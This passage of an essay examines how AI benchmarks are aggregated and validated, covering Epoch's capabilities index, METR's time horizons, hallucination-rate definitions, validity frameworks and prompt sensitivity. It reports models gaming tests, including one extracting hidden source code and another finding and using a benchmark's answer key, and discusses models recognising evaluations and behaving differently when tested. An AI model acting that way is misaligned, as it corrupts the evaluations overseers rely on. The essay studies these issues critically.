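Benchmarks that rank models by how often they beat other models break the third condition. In Zhang and Hardt's example, three models take nine tasks. The first beats the second on six, the second beats the third on seven, and the third beats the first on five, which is another cycle. The first two models tie with 10 wins each. Then a fourth model joins, without changing how any task orders the other three. It loses to the first model on six tasks and to the second on all nine, so the totals become 16 and 19, and the second model takes the lead. (The paper prints 17 for the first model, a miscount that doesn't affect the order.)

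Arrow's theorem does not apply to benchmarks that average scores, because they use more than the order of the systems on each task. But their rankings then depend on the size of the gaps between scores. Suppose system A scores 99 per cent on task 1 and 50 on task 2, while system B scores 90 and 60. B has the higher average, 75 against 74.5. If task 2 consists of yes-no questions and somebody replaces half of its labels with random ones, A's expected score on it stays at 50 and B's falls to 55. A now has the higher average, 74.5 against 72.5, although each task still has the same winner.

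For each of seven such benchmarks, Zhang and Hardt searched for the pattern of random labels that would change the overall ranking most. The more the order of the models differed between tasks, the more the overall ranking could change, with a correlation of 0.96. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose six tasks range from common sense to mathematics, the worst pattern they found reversed 54 per cent of all pairs of models. On SuperGLUE, which has eight fairly similar language tasks, it reversed 12 per cent. These are extreme cases, in which some tasks could lose about 99 per cent of their labels. When every task kept at least half of its labels, the worst pattern found for the Open LLM Leaderboard reversed 13 per cent of pairs.

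They also studied eleven benchmarks that count wins. On each, they kept the top fifth of the models and chose which of the others to include. On more than half of the benchmarks, their choice could move at least one of the leaders by half or more of the possible places.

ImageNet's ranking was much more stable. When Zhang and Hardt split its 1,000 classes at random into 20 tasks, the ranking hardly changed, because the tasks ranked the models similarly. Hardt concludes in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that the stable rankings of the ImageNet era don't extend to multi-task benchmarks for language models. Adding tasks that rank models much as the existing ones do keeps a ranking stable but adds little information about the order. Tasks that rank them differently add information, but then somebody has to decide how much each task counts.

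### Testing whether ability and difficulty add up

A common way to get one scale from many tasks is to assume that each result depends on the system's ability minus the task's difficulty. Additive conjoint measurement tests this assumption using only the order of the results. Its simplest condition, single cancellation, is that two systems must come in the same order on every task. If system A beats system B on task 1 but loses to it on task 2, the condition fails. Each task is equally difficult for both systems, so difficulty cancels out, and the first result implies that A has more ability while the second implies that B does. Unless one of these results is due to chance, no single ability scale fits both systems.

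Passing double cancellation as well would be stronger evidence that ability and difficulty combine additively, but an interval scale also requires some technical conditions that nobody can test directly.

Psychometricians disagree about whether a good fit to an item response model passes this test. Borsboom and Mellenbergh count the Rasch model as a version of conjoint measurement, but others, including George Karabatsos and Andrew Kyngdon, dispute that.

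I think a good fit is evidence of additivity, but weaker evidence than passing the test. Measures of fit usually average over many answers, so a model can fit well overall even if a few systems and tasks consistently violate the conditions. Karabatsos and others have developed statistical methods that check the conditions directly and allow for noise.

The two-parameter model is further from conjoint measurement because it gives each task its own slope as well as its own difficulty. One task can then be harder than another for weak systems but easier for strong ones, so the order of results can violate the additive conditions even if the model is exactly right.

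### Epoch's index

The research organization Epoch AI uses a model of this kind for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the formula:

score = *L*(α(*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope and *L* is the same S-shaped curve as in the two-parameter model. A program searches for the values that best reproduce the known scores. An old model and a new one may have no useful test in common, but they can be compared through other models with scores on both older and newer tests.

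The paper's version used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That is about a fifth of the 6,802 possible model-benchmark pairs, so most checks of double cancellation would be impossible.

The formula does not fix the scale's zero or unit. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch fixed both for its public index by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The best score in early December 2026 was 173, according to Epoch AI's model page *Claude Opus 4.5*.

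Scores can change when Epoch AI adds data and refits the formula. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.97 in the data Epoch downloaded on 1 September, just below GPT-5 Pro's 150.29. By December, Claude Opus 4.5 had 152 and GPT-5 Pro had 151. Their uncertainty ranges had overlapped widely in September, so neither ranking was firm.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model's capabilities. Their formula gives a more capable model a higher expected score on every benchmark. In their data, Claude models tended to score higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and lower than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Some Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. A related analysis found a second dimension, nicknamed "Claudiness", which combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

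The index also depends on how people group questions into benchmarks. If somebody split a benchmark into two similar halves, its questions would count about twice as much, even though no model's answers had changed.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, uses a unit that people already understand. Its time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve, which we can write as:

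*P* = *L*(β(ln *h* − ln *t*))

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *P* is the agent's chance of success, β is the slope and *h* is the horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50 per cent. The formula again subtracts difficulty from ability, but difficulty is based on how long people take rather than on the AI systems' failures.

Human time explains only part of what makes a task hard for AI. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

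METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks. In January 2026, it had 228 tasks, 31 of which take people at least 8 hours (METR, 2026). It had measured human times for only five of those and estimated the rest.

Cheating can matter even more. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often exploited faults in the tests. On one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The horizon depends on how METR scores such attempts:

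| Treatment of cheating | Horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as robust. The highest is more than 4.5 doublings above the lowest. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days, so the choice of scoring rule can make a difference equivalent to roughly 19 months of progress. It can also change the ranking. Metavert lists Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, so GPT-5.6 Sol would be either slightly behind it or far ahead, depending on the scoring rule. As of October 2026, Metavert's table listed no horizon for any newer leading model.

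### Gaps, doublings and "twice as capable"

The two measures support different statements, even where their figures are accurate:

| Statement | Epoch's index | METR's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| One group of models trails another by seven months | Yes | Yes |
| Two gaps are equal | Only on the formula's spacing | Yes, as hours or as ratios |
| The value has doubled | No, the zero is arbitrary | Yes |
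| One model is twice as capable | No | No |

We can calculate how many months one group of models lags another using only the order of their scores and their release dates. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. To calculate the lag for a Chinese model, we find when an American model first reached its score. Stretching part of the scale wouldn't change that date, because the scores would stay in the same order.

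Comparing the gaps between scores requires more than ranking them does. According to Epoch AI, the best models with downloadable weights have been about 8 points behind the best closed ones in 2026, a gap similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch describes the index as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Under the formula, both rises multiply a model's odds of success on any given benchmark by the same factor.

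But the same formula can be written with ratios. Let *K* be e raised to the power of *C*, and *J* be e raised to the power of *D*. Then:

score/(1 − score) = (*K*/*J*)^α

This version predicts exactly the same scores but spaces the models differently, so no benchmark result could show which spacing is right. On the paper's original scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, o1-mini 2.16 and GPT-5 2.65, which puts o1-mini about halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Measured by *K*, it is only 40 per cent of the way.

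Ratios of index scores mean even less, because they depend on where the scale's zero is set. GPT-5's score is 15 per cent higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on the public index and 46 per cent higher on the paper's scale.

Time has a natural zero, so if a model's horizon rises from two hours to four, it has doubled whether we measure it in hours or minutes. But calling the model "twice as capable" assumes that capability is proportional to the horizon. We could equally well equate capability with the logarithm of the horizon, which appears in METR's formula, and then every doubling would add the same amount of capability.

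A task can also take more hours without being more difficult. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems take a person 1,000 hours, but METR counts them as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because people could easily divide the work. A system that can do each problem therefore doesn't need a longer time horizon to do them all.

Claims that progress has sped up also depend on the scale. Epoch AI estimates that growth in the best index score accelerated by 90 per cent in April 2024, and compares this with a 40 per cent acceleration in METR's horizon that October. Spacing the index differently could increase, reduce or remove the acceleration in its scores. A horizon with a constant doubling time grows steadily on a logarithmic scale but accelerates when plotted in hours. "The doubling time has become shorter" avoids this ambiguity because it specifies which kind of growth has changed.

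Ho and colleagues also tested their method for detecting accelerations on simulated data. When the data contained no acceleration, the method still reported one 38 per cent of the time on average, so they recommend using it with other evidence. The similar change in METR's horizon is evidence of that kind.

### Can an index earn its place by prediction?

A forecaster of AI progress could reply that the spacing doesn't matter as long as the index predicts well. Ho and colleagues have some evidence that the index does predict well. They used about 60 per cent of the models in METR's data to fit a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon, and kept the rest to check the fit. The index explained 85 per cent of the variation in horizons. GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, explained 75 per cent, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62 per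 cent. FrontierMath explained 97 per cent, but with only about ten models.

Forecasting the index itself is a harder test. Epoch fitted a trend to the scores of the leading reasoning models up to June 2026 and forecast a best score of 168.8 for 3 December, with a 90 per cent range from 165.2 to 175.0. The actual best score in early December was 173. Extending the trend from before reasoning models, 6 points a year, would have given about 147. The forecast was therefore accurate over six months, but a similar one made before training methods changed would have been far too low over two years.

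The index can also help check other measurements. When Epoch launched it, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon. GPT-5.6 Sol had 161 points in September, 11 more than GPT-5. By that rule, its horizon would be about 10 or 11 hours, close to METR's estimate with cheating counted as failure. But the same rule gives Claude Opus 4.6, at 155 points, about 4.6 hours, far below the 12 hours that Metavert lists, so the agreement for Sol may be partly luck. For a model with 173 points, the rule gives about 55 hours, which METR's current tasks can't check reliably.

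These predictions are a good reason to use the index, but they can't establish that its intervals are equal, since the version with ratios predicts the same benchmark scores. Still, scientists often choose the scale on which their laws are simplest. On Epoch's scale, the best models' capability has risen in nearly straight lines over time, apart from the change when reasoning models arrived. The fitting program uses no dates, so it didn't build in this pattern. That is a sensible reason to prefer this spacing, as long as people who compare gaps remember that it is partly a convention.

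Most of the evidence also concerns predicting one set of test results from another. Epoch warns that a highly specialized model may get a low index score despite being very capable in its own field, so it publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. The cybersecurity index includes many tests that the general index leaves out. That index, or a simulated network, is a better starting point than the general score for someone who wants to know whether a model can break into a network.

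## Are the measurement methods of the social sciences enough for AI?

Social scientists have spent more than fifty years measuring things such as democracy, ideology and media bias, which people define differently and nobody can read off an instrument. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, think that measuring stereotyping or reasoning in an AI system is the same kind of problem and can be done with the same methods. They adapt a framework that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001. The framework is mostly a sequence of steps with checks along the way, and it has no axioms.

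### From a word to a number

Wallach and colleagues distinguish four levels:

- the background concept, which is everything people mean by a word;
- the systematized concept, which is one explicit definition that connects the word to things people can observe;
- the measurement instruments, such as guidelines for human annotators, classifiers and scoring rules;
- the measurements themselves.

Their main example is text in a chatbot's replies that demeans social groups. At the first level, the concept covers every group and every idea of what is demeaning. To reach the second, researchers might choose three groups (women, people over 40 and people with disabilities) and list patterns of language that demean them, such as comparing a group to animals, objects or a disease. They then define the amount of demeaning text in a reply as the number of times these patterns occur. To reach the third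 level, they choose annotators, write guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and run a pilot.

They also have to decide which replies to collect. Replies from ordinary use show what a typical user is likely to see, while replies to people trying to provoke the system are more useful for designing safeguards. The same instrument could give very different numbers for the two sets.

Wallach and colleagues then recommend seven kinds of evidence about whether the numbers mean what they are supposed to mean:

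| Kind of validity | Question | A problem it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Does the approach look reasonable? | The list of patterns leaves out common slurs |
| Content | Does the definition cover the concept, and does the instrument follow the definition? | The list leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational" |
| Convergent | Do the results agree with other measures of the same or a similar concept? | A classifier trained on the same patterns gives different counts |
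| Discriminant | Do the results differ from measures of other concepts? | The counts merely track hostile language |
| Hypothesis | Do the results fit what people already know? | Users often complain about demeaning text, but not about the replies with high counts |
| Predictive | Do the results predict other things they should be related to? | The counts don't predict whether the user had mentioned one of the groups |
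| Consequential | What happens when people use the results? | A filter blocks advice that members of these groups wanted about their own lives |

A failed check doesn't always show where the fault is. If the counts disagree with those of a classifier built on the same definition, either the annotators or the classifier must be wrong. If the classifier uses another definition, the definitions may be the problem. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024), an earlier paper by much the same team, calls such faults slippage between the four levels.

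Writing the definition down separately also exposes assumptions that are easy to miss in code. Suppose one reply compares a group to animals twice and another compares it to a disease once, so they score 2 and 1. The first reply contains twice as many patterns, but it contains twice as much demeaning content only if every pattern demeans people equally. Members of the three groups can challenge that assumption without knowing how to program.

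According to Wallach and colleagues, AI researchers often test for a concept without first defining it. For example, people use both MATH and FrontierMath to evaluate mathematical reasoning, but MATH is about "problem-solving abilities" and FrontierMath is about AI's potential contributions to mathematical research. Some scores on mathematics benchmarks were also correlated with how often particular numbers appeared in a system's training data. This is a failure of discriminant validity, because a measure of reasoning should not be correlated with how common a number is.

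### What Olympiad scores can support

Evaluators rarely get to design a new test for every claim. More often they have a score and want to know what they can conclude from it, which is where Salaudeen and colleagues begin. In their example, a system correctly answers 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and somebody makes two claims:

1. The system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook.
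2. The system has reached the level of a human expert in mathematical reasoning.

The first claim is about what Salaudeen and colleagues call a criterion, something people can measure directly. They find the inference from Olympiad problems reasonable because these problems often involve linear algebra. That is doubtful, since Olympiad problems are meant to need only school mathematics. But an evaluator can check the inference directly by giving the system the textbook questions. With results from many systems on both tests, the evaluator could also use ordinary statistics to calculate how well one score predicts the other. Salaudeen and colleagues accept that such a prediction can be useful even if nobody can define mathematical reasoning.

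The second claim is about a construct, so it cannot be tested directly. Human reasoning also includes common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking, and Olympiad problems reveal little about these. To support the claim, an evaluator would have to show that the test covers the parts of reasoning and that its scores agree with other measures of reasoning but differ from measures of memory.

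Interpreting that evidence requires what psychologists call a nomological network, a map of how constructs should relate to each other and to observable results. Salaudeen and colleagues call this network a "missing piece" in AI evaluation, so an evaluator who follows their method learns what evidence the second claim needs but can't yet collect all of it. The social sciences have a method for testing theories of reasoning, but they can't supply a finished theory of how language models reason.

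On the hardest questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science test, experts with doctorates get 65 per cent right, while skilled non-experts with web access get only 34 per cent. This gap is good evidence that the test requires expertise, but it is consistent with a test of either specialist knowledge or scientific reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues find it unclear which one GPQA measures.

They also require stronger evidence when the possible harm is greater. A claim that a system reasons well needs much stronger support if a hospital will use it to decide which patients to treat first than if someone will use it to solve puzzles in a game.

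### A rate that depends on how much a system knows

A definition can change the result even when the questions have clear answers. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models 3,000 factual questions in a test called AA-Omniscience. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), who introduced it in *AA-Omniscience*, argue that most benchmarks reward guessing, because a wrong answer costs no more than admitting ignorance. So besides accuracy, the firm publishes a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as:

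rate = false answers/(false answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The denominator leaves out every question that the model got right. Suppose that two systems each face 100 questions. System P gets 90 right, answers 6 falsely and declines 4. System Q gets 40 right, answers 6 falsely and declines 54. There are at least three ways to calculate how often they give false answers:

| False answers as a share of | System P | System Q | Better system |
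|---|---|---|---|
| Questions not answered correctly (the published rate) | 6/10 = 60% | 6/60 = 10% | Q |
| All questions | 6/100 = 6% | 6/100 = 6% | Neither |
| Answers given | 6/96 = 6% | 6/46 = 13% | P |

Someone deciding whether to believe an answer they have received needs the last row. A company estimating how many errors to expect from a fixed amount of work needs the middle row. A researcher studying whether systems recognize the limits of their knowledge needs something closer to the published rate. But P and Q missed different questions, so the researcher could compare them more fairly on the questions that both missed.

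Real models differ in similar ways. In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting had the best accuracy, 79 per cent. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of false ones, was 67. It therefore gave false answers to about 12 of every 100 questions, or about 57 per cent of the 21 it didn't get right. For LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, this last rate was 8 per cent. In September, on an earlier set of questions, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1 per cent, for another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B. A model can get a rate this low by declining nearly every question it can't answer, however little it knows. Low rates aren't limited to small models, though, since Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 4 per cent.

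Changes in the rate are just as easy to misread, because the rate can halve without any reduction in false answers. If system P declined 10 of the questions it used to get right, its rate would fall from 60 to 30 per cent, but it would still give 6 false answers. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra "hallucinates half as much" as GPT-5.6 Sol, because the rate had fallen from 92 to 51 per cent. This claim is fair, since accuracy also rose by 4 points. If Sol got 50 of 100 questions right, for example, it gave 46 false answers, while Astra got 54 right and gave about 23 false answers.

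Some readers use the wrong denominator for the rate. The newsletter article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* described it as the share of all answers that were wrong, and reported a model with 54 per cent accuracy and a rate of 88 per cent. Under that definition, the two figures could not total more than 100 per cent, but they total 142.

Ordinary statistics can't settle which ratio to use, though this test is careful by statistical standards. With 3,000 questions, the standard error of an accuracy of 79 per cent is less than one point. Artificial Analysis also keeps some questions private. Across 86 models, the net scores on public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average, so leaked questions can't explain much of the scores. But neither result makes the rate a better or worse guide to whether someone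 should trust an answer.

The definition of a hallucination is also open to question. Artificial Analysis says the rate measures how often a model answers incorrectly when it should have refused or admitted ignorance. Suppose a system accurately estimates that it has a 70 per cent chance of being right on each of 20 questions. It answers them all and gets 14 right and 6 wrong. A right answer adds as much to the net score as a wrong one subtracts, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above half. But all 6 mistakes count as hallucinations, and the rate on these questions is 100 per cent. That count is correct if "hallucination" means a false answer, but if it means answering without good reason, the system may not have hallucinated at all, and an evaluator would have to record its confidence to find out.

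Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10 per cent in the firm's headline index, and restraint (one minus the hallucination rate) a weight of 5 per cent. System P would get 9 + 2 = 11 points from these, and system Q 4 + 4.5 = 8.5. The weights are a judgement about how much knowledge is worth compared with caution, and a law firm might reasonably choose different ones.

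### What 445 benchmarks left out

Bean and colleagues wanted to find out how often benchmark designers define and justify what they measure. They searched 46,114 papers from leading machine learning and language processing conferences from 2018 to 2024. They used a language model to help narrow these down, and 29 experts then reviewed the 445 papers that introduced a relevant benchmark. The experts answered 21 questions about each benchmark, covering what it was meant to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the claims.

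| Fault | Share of benchmarks | What it takes to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| No error estimate or statistical test | 84% | Ordinary statistics |
| At least some tasks chosen because they were easy to obtain | 39% | Ordinary statistics, once somebody has defined the full range of tasks |
| No definition of what the test measures | 22% | A theory of the concept |
| A definition that people dispute or that remains unclear | 37% | A theory of the concept |
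| No evidence that the test measures what it should | 47% | A theory of the concept, to decide what would count as evidence |

These figures are approximate. Two reviewers independently assessed a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper.

The most common fault is a lack of error bars, which were missing from five out of six of these benchmarks. Fixing it takes no theory of measurement. Critics and defenders of ordinary practice often talk as though evaluators already use ordinary statistics, but someone who thinks observation and statistics are enough can fairly reply that most of the field hasn't tried them.

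A statistician can recognize a biased sample, but only after someone has said what the test is supposed to measure. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, a mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't predict how a model will handle large numbers. The questions are therefore a biased sample if the benchmark is supposed to measure arithmetic in general.

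The longest example in Bean and colleagues' review is GSM8K, which they consider a generally valid measure of how well a model solves school mathematics problems. Models did noticeably worse on a new set of similar questions, which suggests that the original questions had leaked into the models' training data. This check required only new questions and a comparison of scores. But GSM8K's designers also describe it as a way to study reasoning, and say its difficulty comes from both reading comprehension and logic. The reviewers suggest rating how much of each skill every problem needs. That requires an account of what separates reading from logic, which a larger sample wouldn't provide.

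### Borrowed tests and borrowed methods

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, object to a more direct kind of borrowing, in which researchers give language models intelligence tests, personality questionnaires and professional exams made for people. They compare this to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where a reading of 0 would not mean that the robot is dead.

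The designers of a psychological test choose and weight its questions using answers from a particular population, such as English-speaking adults. A common model of an answer *X* is:

*X* = α + λξ + ε

Here ξ is the strength of the trait, ε is noise, and α is a constant. The loading λ measures how strongly the answer depends on the trait. If the loadings differ between two groups, the same answer is not equally good evidence of the trait in both. Researchers therefore check a test for invariance before comparing groups.

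Sühr and colleagues checked one statement from a personality questionnaire, "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which is supposed to indicate open-mindedness. The statement's loading on that trait was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people and 0.25 when GPT-4 was given the questionnaire 100 times. The square of the loading is the share of the variation in answers that the trait accounts for, 36 per cent for people and about 6 per cent for GPT-4.

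This comparison is weakened by a difference in where the answers came from: the human answers came from 470 people, while the GPT-4 answers came from one model whose output is partly random. Asking one person the same questions 100 times might also give low loadings. On 18 of the statements, GPT-4's answers didn't vary at all. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is disputable, but report that other ways of creating variation, such as telling the model to play different characters, didn't produce invariance either.

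Their point about average scores doesn't depend on that experiment. A program can pick the same answer every time and still get averages close to people's, which researchers sometimes treat as evidence of a human-like personality. In one human sample, the averages for the five main traits lay between 2.89 and 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. Some statements in these questionnaires are worded in the opposite direction, and their scores are reversed. If half the statements are reversed, a program that always picks 5 gets 5 on one half and 1 on the other, for an average of 3, which is within the range of the human averages.

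The problem also affects tests made for AI. Of MMLU's 14,042 questions, 1,763 are on law and 303 are on chemistry. A model that improves by 10 points in law gains about 1.3 points overall, while the same improvement in chemistry adds about 0.2. This doesn't matter if the overall score is only a tally of correct answers, but if it measures general intelligence, then training a model on law would make it more intelligent than training it equally well on chemistry, which Sühr and colleagues consider absurd.

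This is a strong case against giving human tests to AI systems, but hardly one against borrowing the methods of psychometrics, since the loadings and the idea of invariance both come from that field. Sühr and colleagues want researchers to use these methods to build new tests, and Wallach and colleagues likewise don't recommend giving human tests to AI systems. Chollet (2019) had already distinguished the tests from the methods in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, partly because developers can see the tasks in a human test and program the solutions. More recently, *Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment* (2026) used psychometric methods to validate an instrument built for AI, in which one language model rates others on nine dimensions of how they work through problems. The researchers treat the rating model as an instrument that also needs checking.

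The objection does apply to one step, calibration. To calibrate a test, psychometricians need a representative sample from a population, and it isn't clear what such a sample would be for language models. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many of them were variants of a few originals, so they are not like 4,500 unrelated people. Researchers can still calculate loadings from such a list, but they can't assume that the results apply to a new model.

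### Do the frameworks lead to better decisions?

Researchers have published plenty of advice on how to evaluate AI. *Evaluation Cards* collected 730 recommended practices from 52 studies. Researchers have also begun to check validity on a larger scale. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), for example, tests 56 benchmarks for convergent and discriminant validity. It is much harder to find evidence that people who follow the advice choose better systems or release fewer dangerous ones.

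The main proposals for applying social science measurement to AI don't provide evidence that it leads to better results. Salaudeen and colleagues present their framework as a theoretical foundation and leave empirical investigation to later work. Wallach and colleagues warn that better measurements won't inevitably improve how people develop or regulate AI, and add that when social scientists have come to understand a problem better, policies have often not improved. Bean and colleagues recorded what benchmark papers contain, but didn't test whether benchmarks that followed good practice predicted anything better than the rest.

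Two studies do provide indirect evidence that this kind of work could help decision-makers, though neither observed anyone making a decision. Sühr and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jung and others, which found that language models' rankings on questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality were a poor guide to their rankings on related tasks. A company that chose the model with the least sexist answers could therefore have ended up with one that behaved worse in use, and checking the questionnaire's predictive validity would have revealed this risk. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, describing what each question requires improved forecasts on unfamiliar benchmarks.

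The benefit probably also depends on how a measurement is used. A team that uses a benchmark only to guide its research may gain little from seven kinds of validity evidence, while a regulator who has to defend a threshold could gain much more.

A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could ask buyers to use the published results for several models to choose one for a particular job, such as answering customers' tax questions. Half the buyers would see only accuracy and the hallucination rate. The others would also see the share of all questions that got a false answer and the share of answers given that were false, and would have to write down which kind of error matters for the job. The researchers could then run the chosen models on real customers' questions and count the false answers.

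## Does AI raise measurement problems that have no precedent?

Psychologists and survey researchers designed their methods for people, and AI systems violate many of the assumptions behind those methods. That alone doesn't justify a new theory, because people violate the assumptions too, and statisticians have often found ways to work around the violations, as they did for test questions that come in groups.

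It is fairer to call a problem distinctive only if it breaks an assumption that every version of the existing methods needs, however much data is available. A problem that is merely bigger in AI than in people doesn't qualify. Neither does one that researchers already can't solve when measuring humans, since it may be serious but isn't new.

### Prompts, judges and settings

A language model's score depends on how evaluators phrase the questions, what settings they choose and who or what marks the answers, just as a student's essay mark depends on the topic and the marker. In 1963 Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser introduced generalizability theory, which deals with such problems by treating a score as one draw from all the scores the tester would have been equally willing to accept. The tester estimates how much scores vary with each condition, such as the topic or the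 marker, and uses the estimates to plan a better test.

Suppose that system A's 82 per cent comes from 1,000 questions in a single prompt format. The choice of questions gives the score a standard error of about 1.2 points. Suppose also that scores vary between equally reasonable formats with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the two sources of error are independent, their variances add up:

| Design | Total error in points |
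|---|---|
| 1,000 questions, one format | √(1.2² + 4²) = 4.2 |
| 10,000 questions, one format | √(1.2²/10 + 4²) = 4.0 |
| 1,000 questions, ten formats | √(1.2² + 4²/10) = 1.7 |

Asking ten times as many questions hardly reduces the error, because they all share the same format. An evaluator who ignores formats would report that the error fell from 1.2 points to 0.4, when it really fell from 4.2 to 4.0.

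Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found the same pattern in real data. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two answers is better, Messing replaced the voters with one AI judge using one prompt. With 2,000 comparisons, the usual 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the average over all the judges and prompts in the study only 78 per cent of the time, less often than with 100 comparisons. In two other applications, one on safety and one on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 per cent smaller than the corrected ones, so the corrected errors were more than twice as large. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites an earlier figure from Messing of 40 to 60 per cent.

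On many tests, though, the spread may be smaller than the 4 points in the example. On MMLU, Messing's four prompts gave accuracies between 83.9 and 85.3 per cent, and wording accounted for only 2.7 per cent of the variance of the average score. On the safety benchmark AILuminate, wording accounted for less than 0.5 per cent, while the choice of AI judge accounted for 43.8 per cent. Using three prompts and three judges there would cut the standard error by 49 per cent at nine times the cost. Adding two more prompts and running everything eight times would reduce it by only another 5 per cent, at 120 times the original cost.

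Messing also cites *Brittlebench* (2026), which found a much larger effect, with rewordings explaining nearly half of the variation in performance. The two results may be compatible, because *Brittlebench* analyzes variation in answers to individual questions, where a new wording can improve performance on some questions and worsen it on others. These effects largely cancel out in an average over many questions.

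Generalizability theory also has separate errors for rankings and levels. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on applying it to language models, gives this coefficient for rankings:

Eρ² = σ²(*p*)/(σ²(*p*) + σ²(δ))

Here σ²(*p*) is the real variation between the things measured, and σ²(δ) includes only errors that can change their order. A format that lowers every system's score by 4 points therefore adds no error to a ranking, but it does add error when scores are compared with a threshold. If the format instead affects systems A and B independently, with a standard deviation of 4 points for each, the paired error of A's 3-point lead rises from 1.2 points to √(1.2² + 4² + 4²), or 5.8.

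Someone still has to decide which prompts are equally acceptable. Messing tried a fifth prompt for MMLU that didn't tell models to answer with a letter, so many of their answers were cut off. Counting the cut-off answers as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7 to 70 per cent. Messing excluded the prompt because it changed the answer format. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* calls this kind of decision substantive rather than technical, because a paraphrase that adds a criterion is a different instrument.

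But examiners have to make the same decision about essay topics. Jo and Wilson describe systematic mistakes that shift with a question's wording, but even these become another source of variance once evaluators sample the wordings. Sensitivity to prompts is therefore a good reason to use generalizability theory, which is over sixty years old, rather than replace it.

### When a system recognizes the test

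In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had inferred from the unusually specific questions in BrowseComp, a test of web research, that they came from a benchmark. It then worked out which one, found the answer key and used it. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) discusses this case and the more general worry that systems may behave well during safety tests and worse afterwards.

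Recognition of tests is well documented. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) found that leading models distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use at rates well above chance. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work in which Anthropic examined a model's internal activity and found signs of recognition on about 26 per cent of the problems in one coding benchmark and in under 1 per cent of real conversations. In about 9 per cent of transcripts from a different evaluation, a model said that it might be in a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues take these figures as evidence that silent recognition is much more common than spoken recognition, but figures from different tests can't establish how much more common it is.

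It is less clear whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments that made models more or less aware of being tested. In one, safety-related behaviour changed, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. In another, adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. In a third, the answers of open-weight reasoning models changed little, if at all. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator has already declined to issue an assessment of one leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable.

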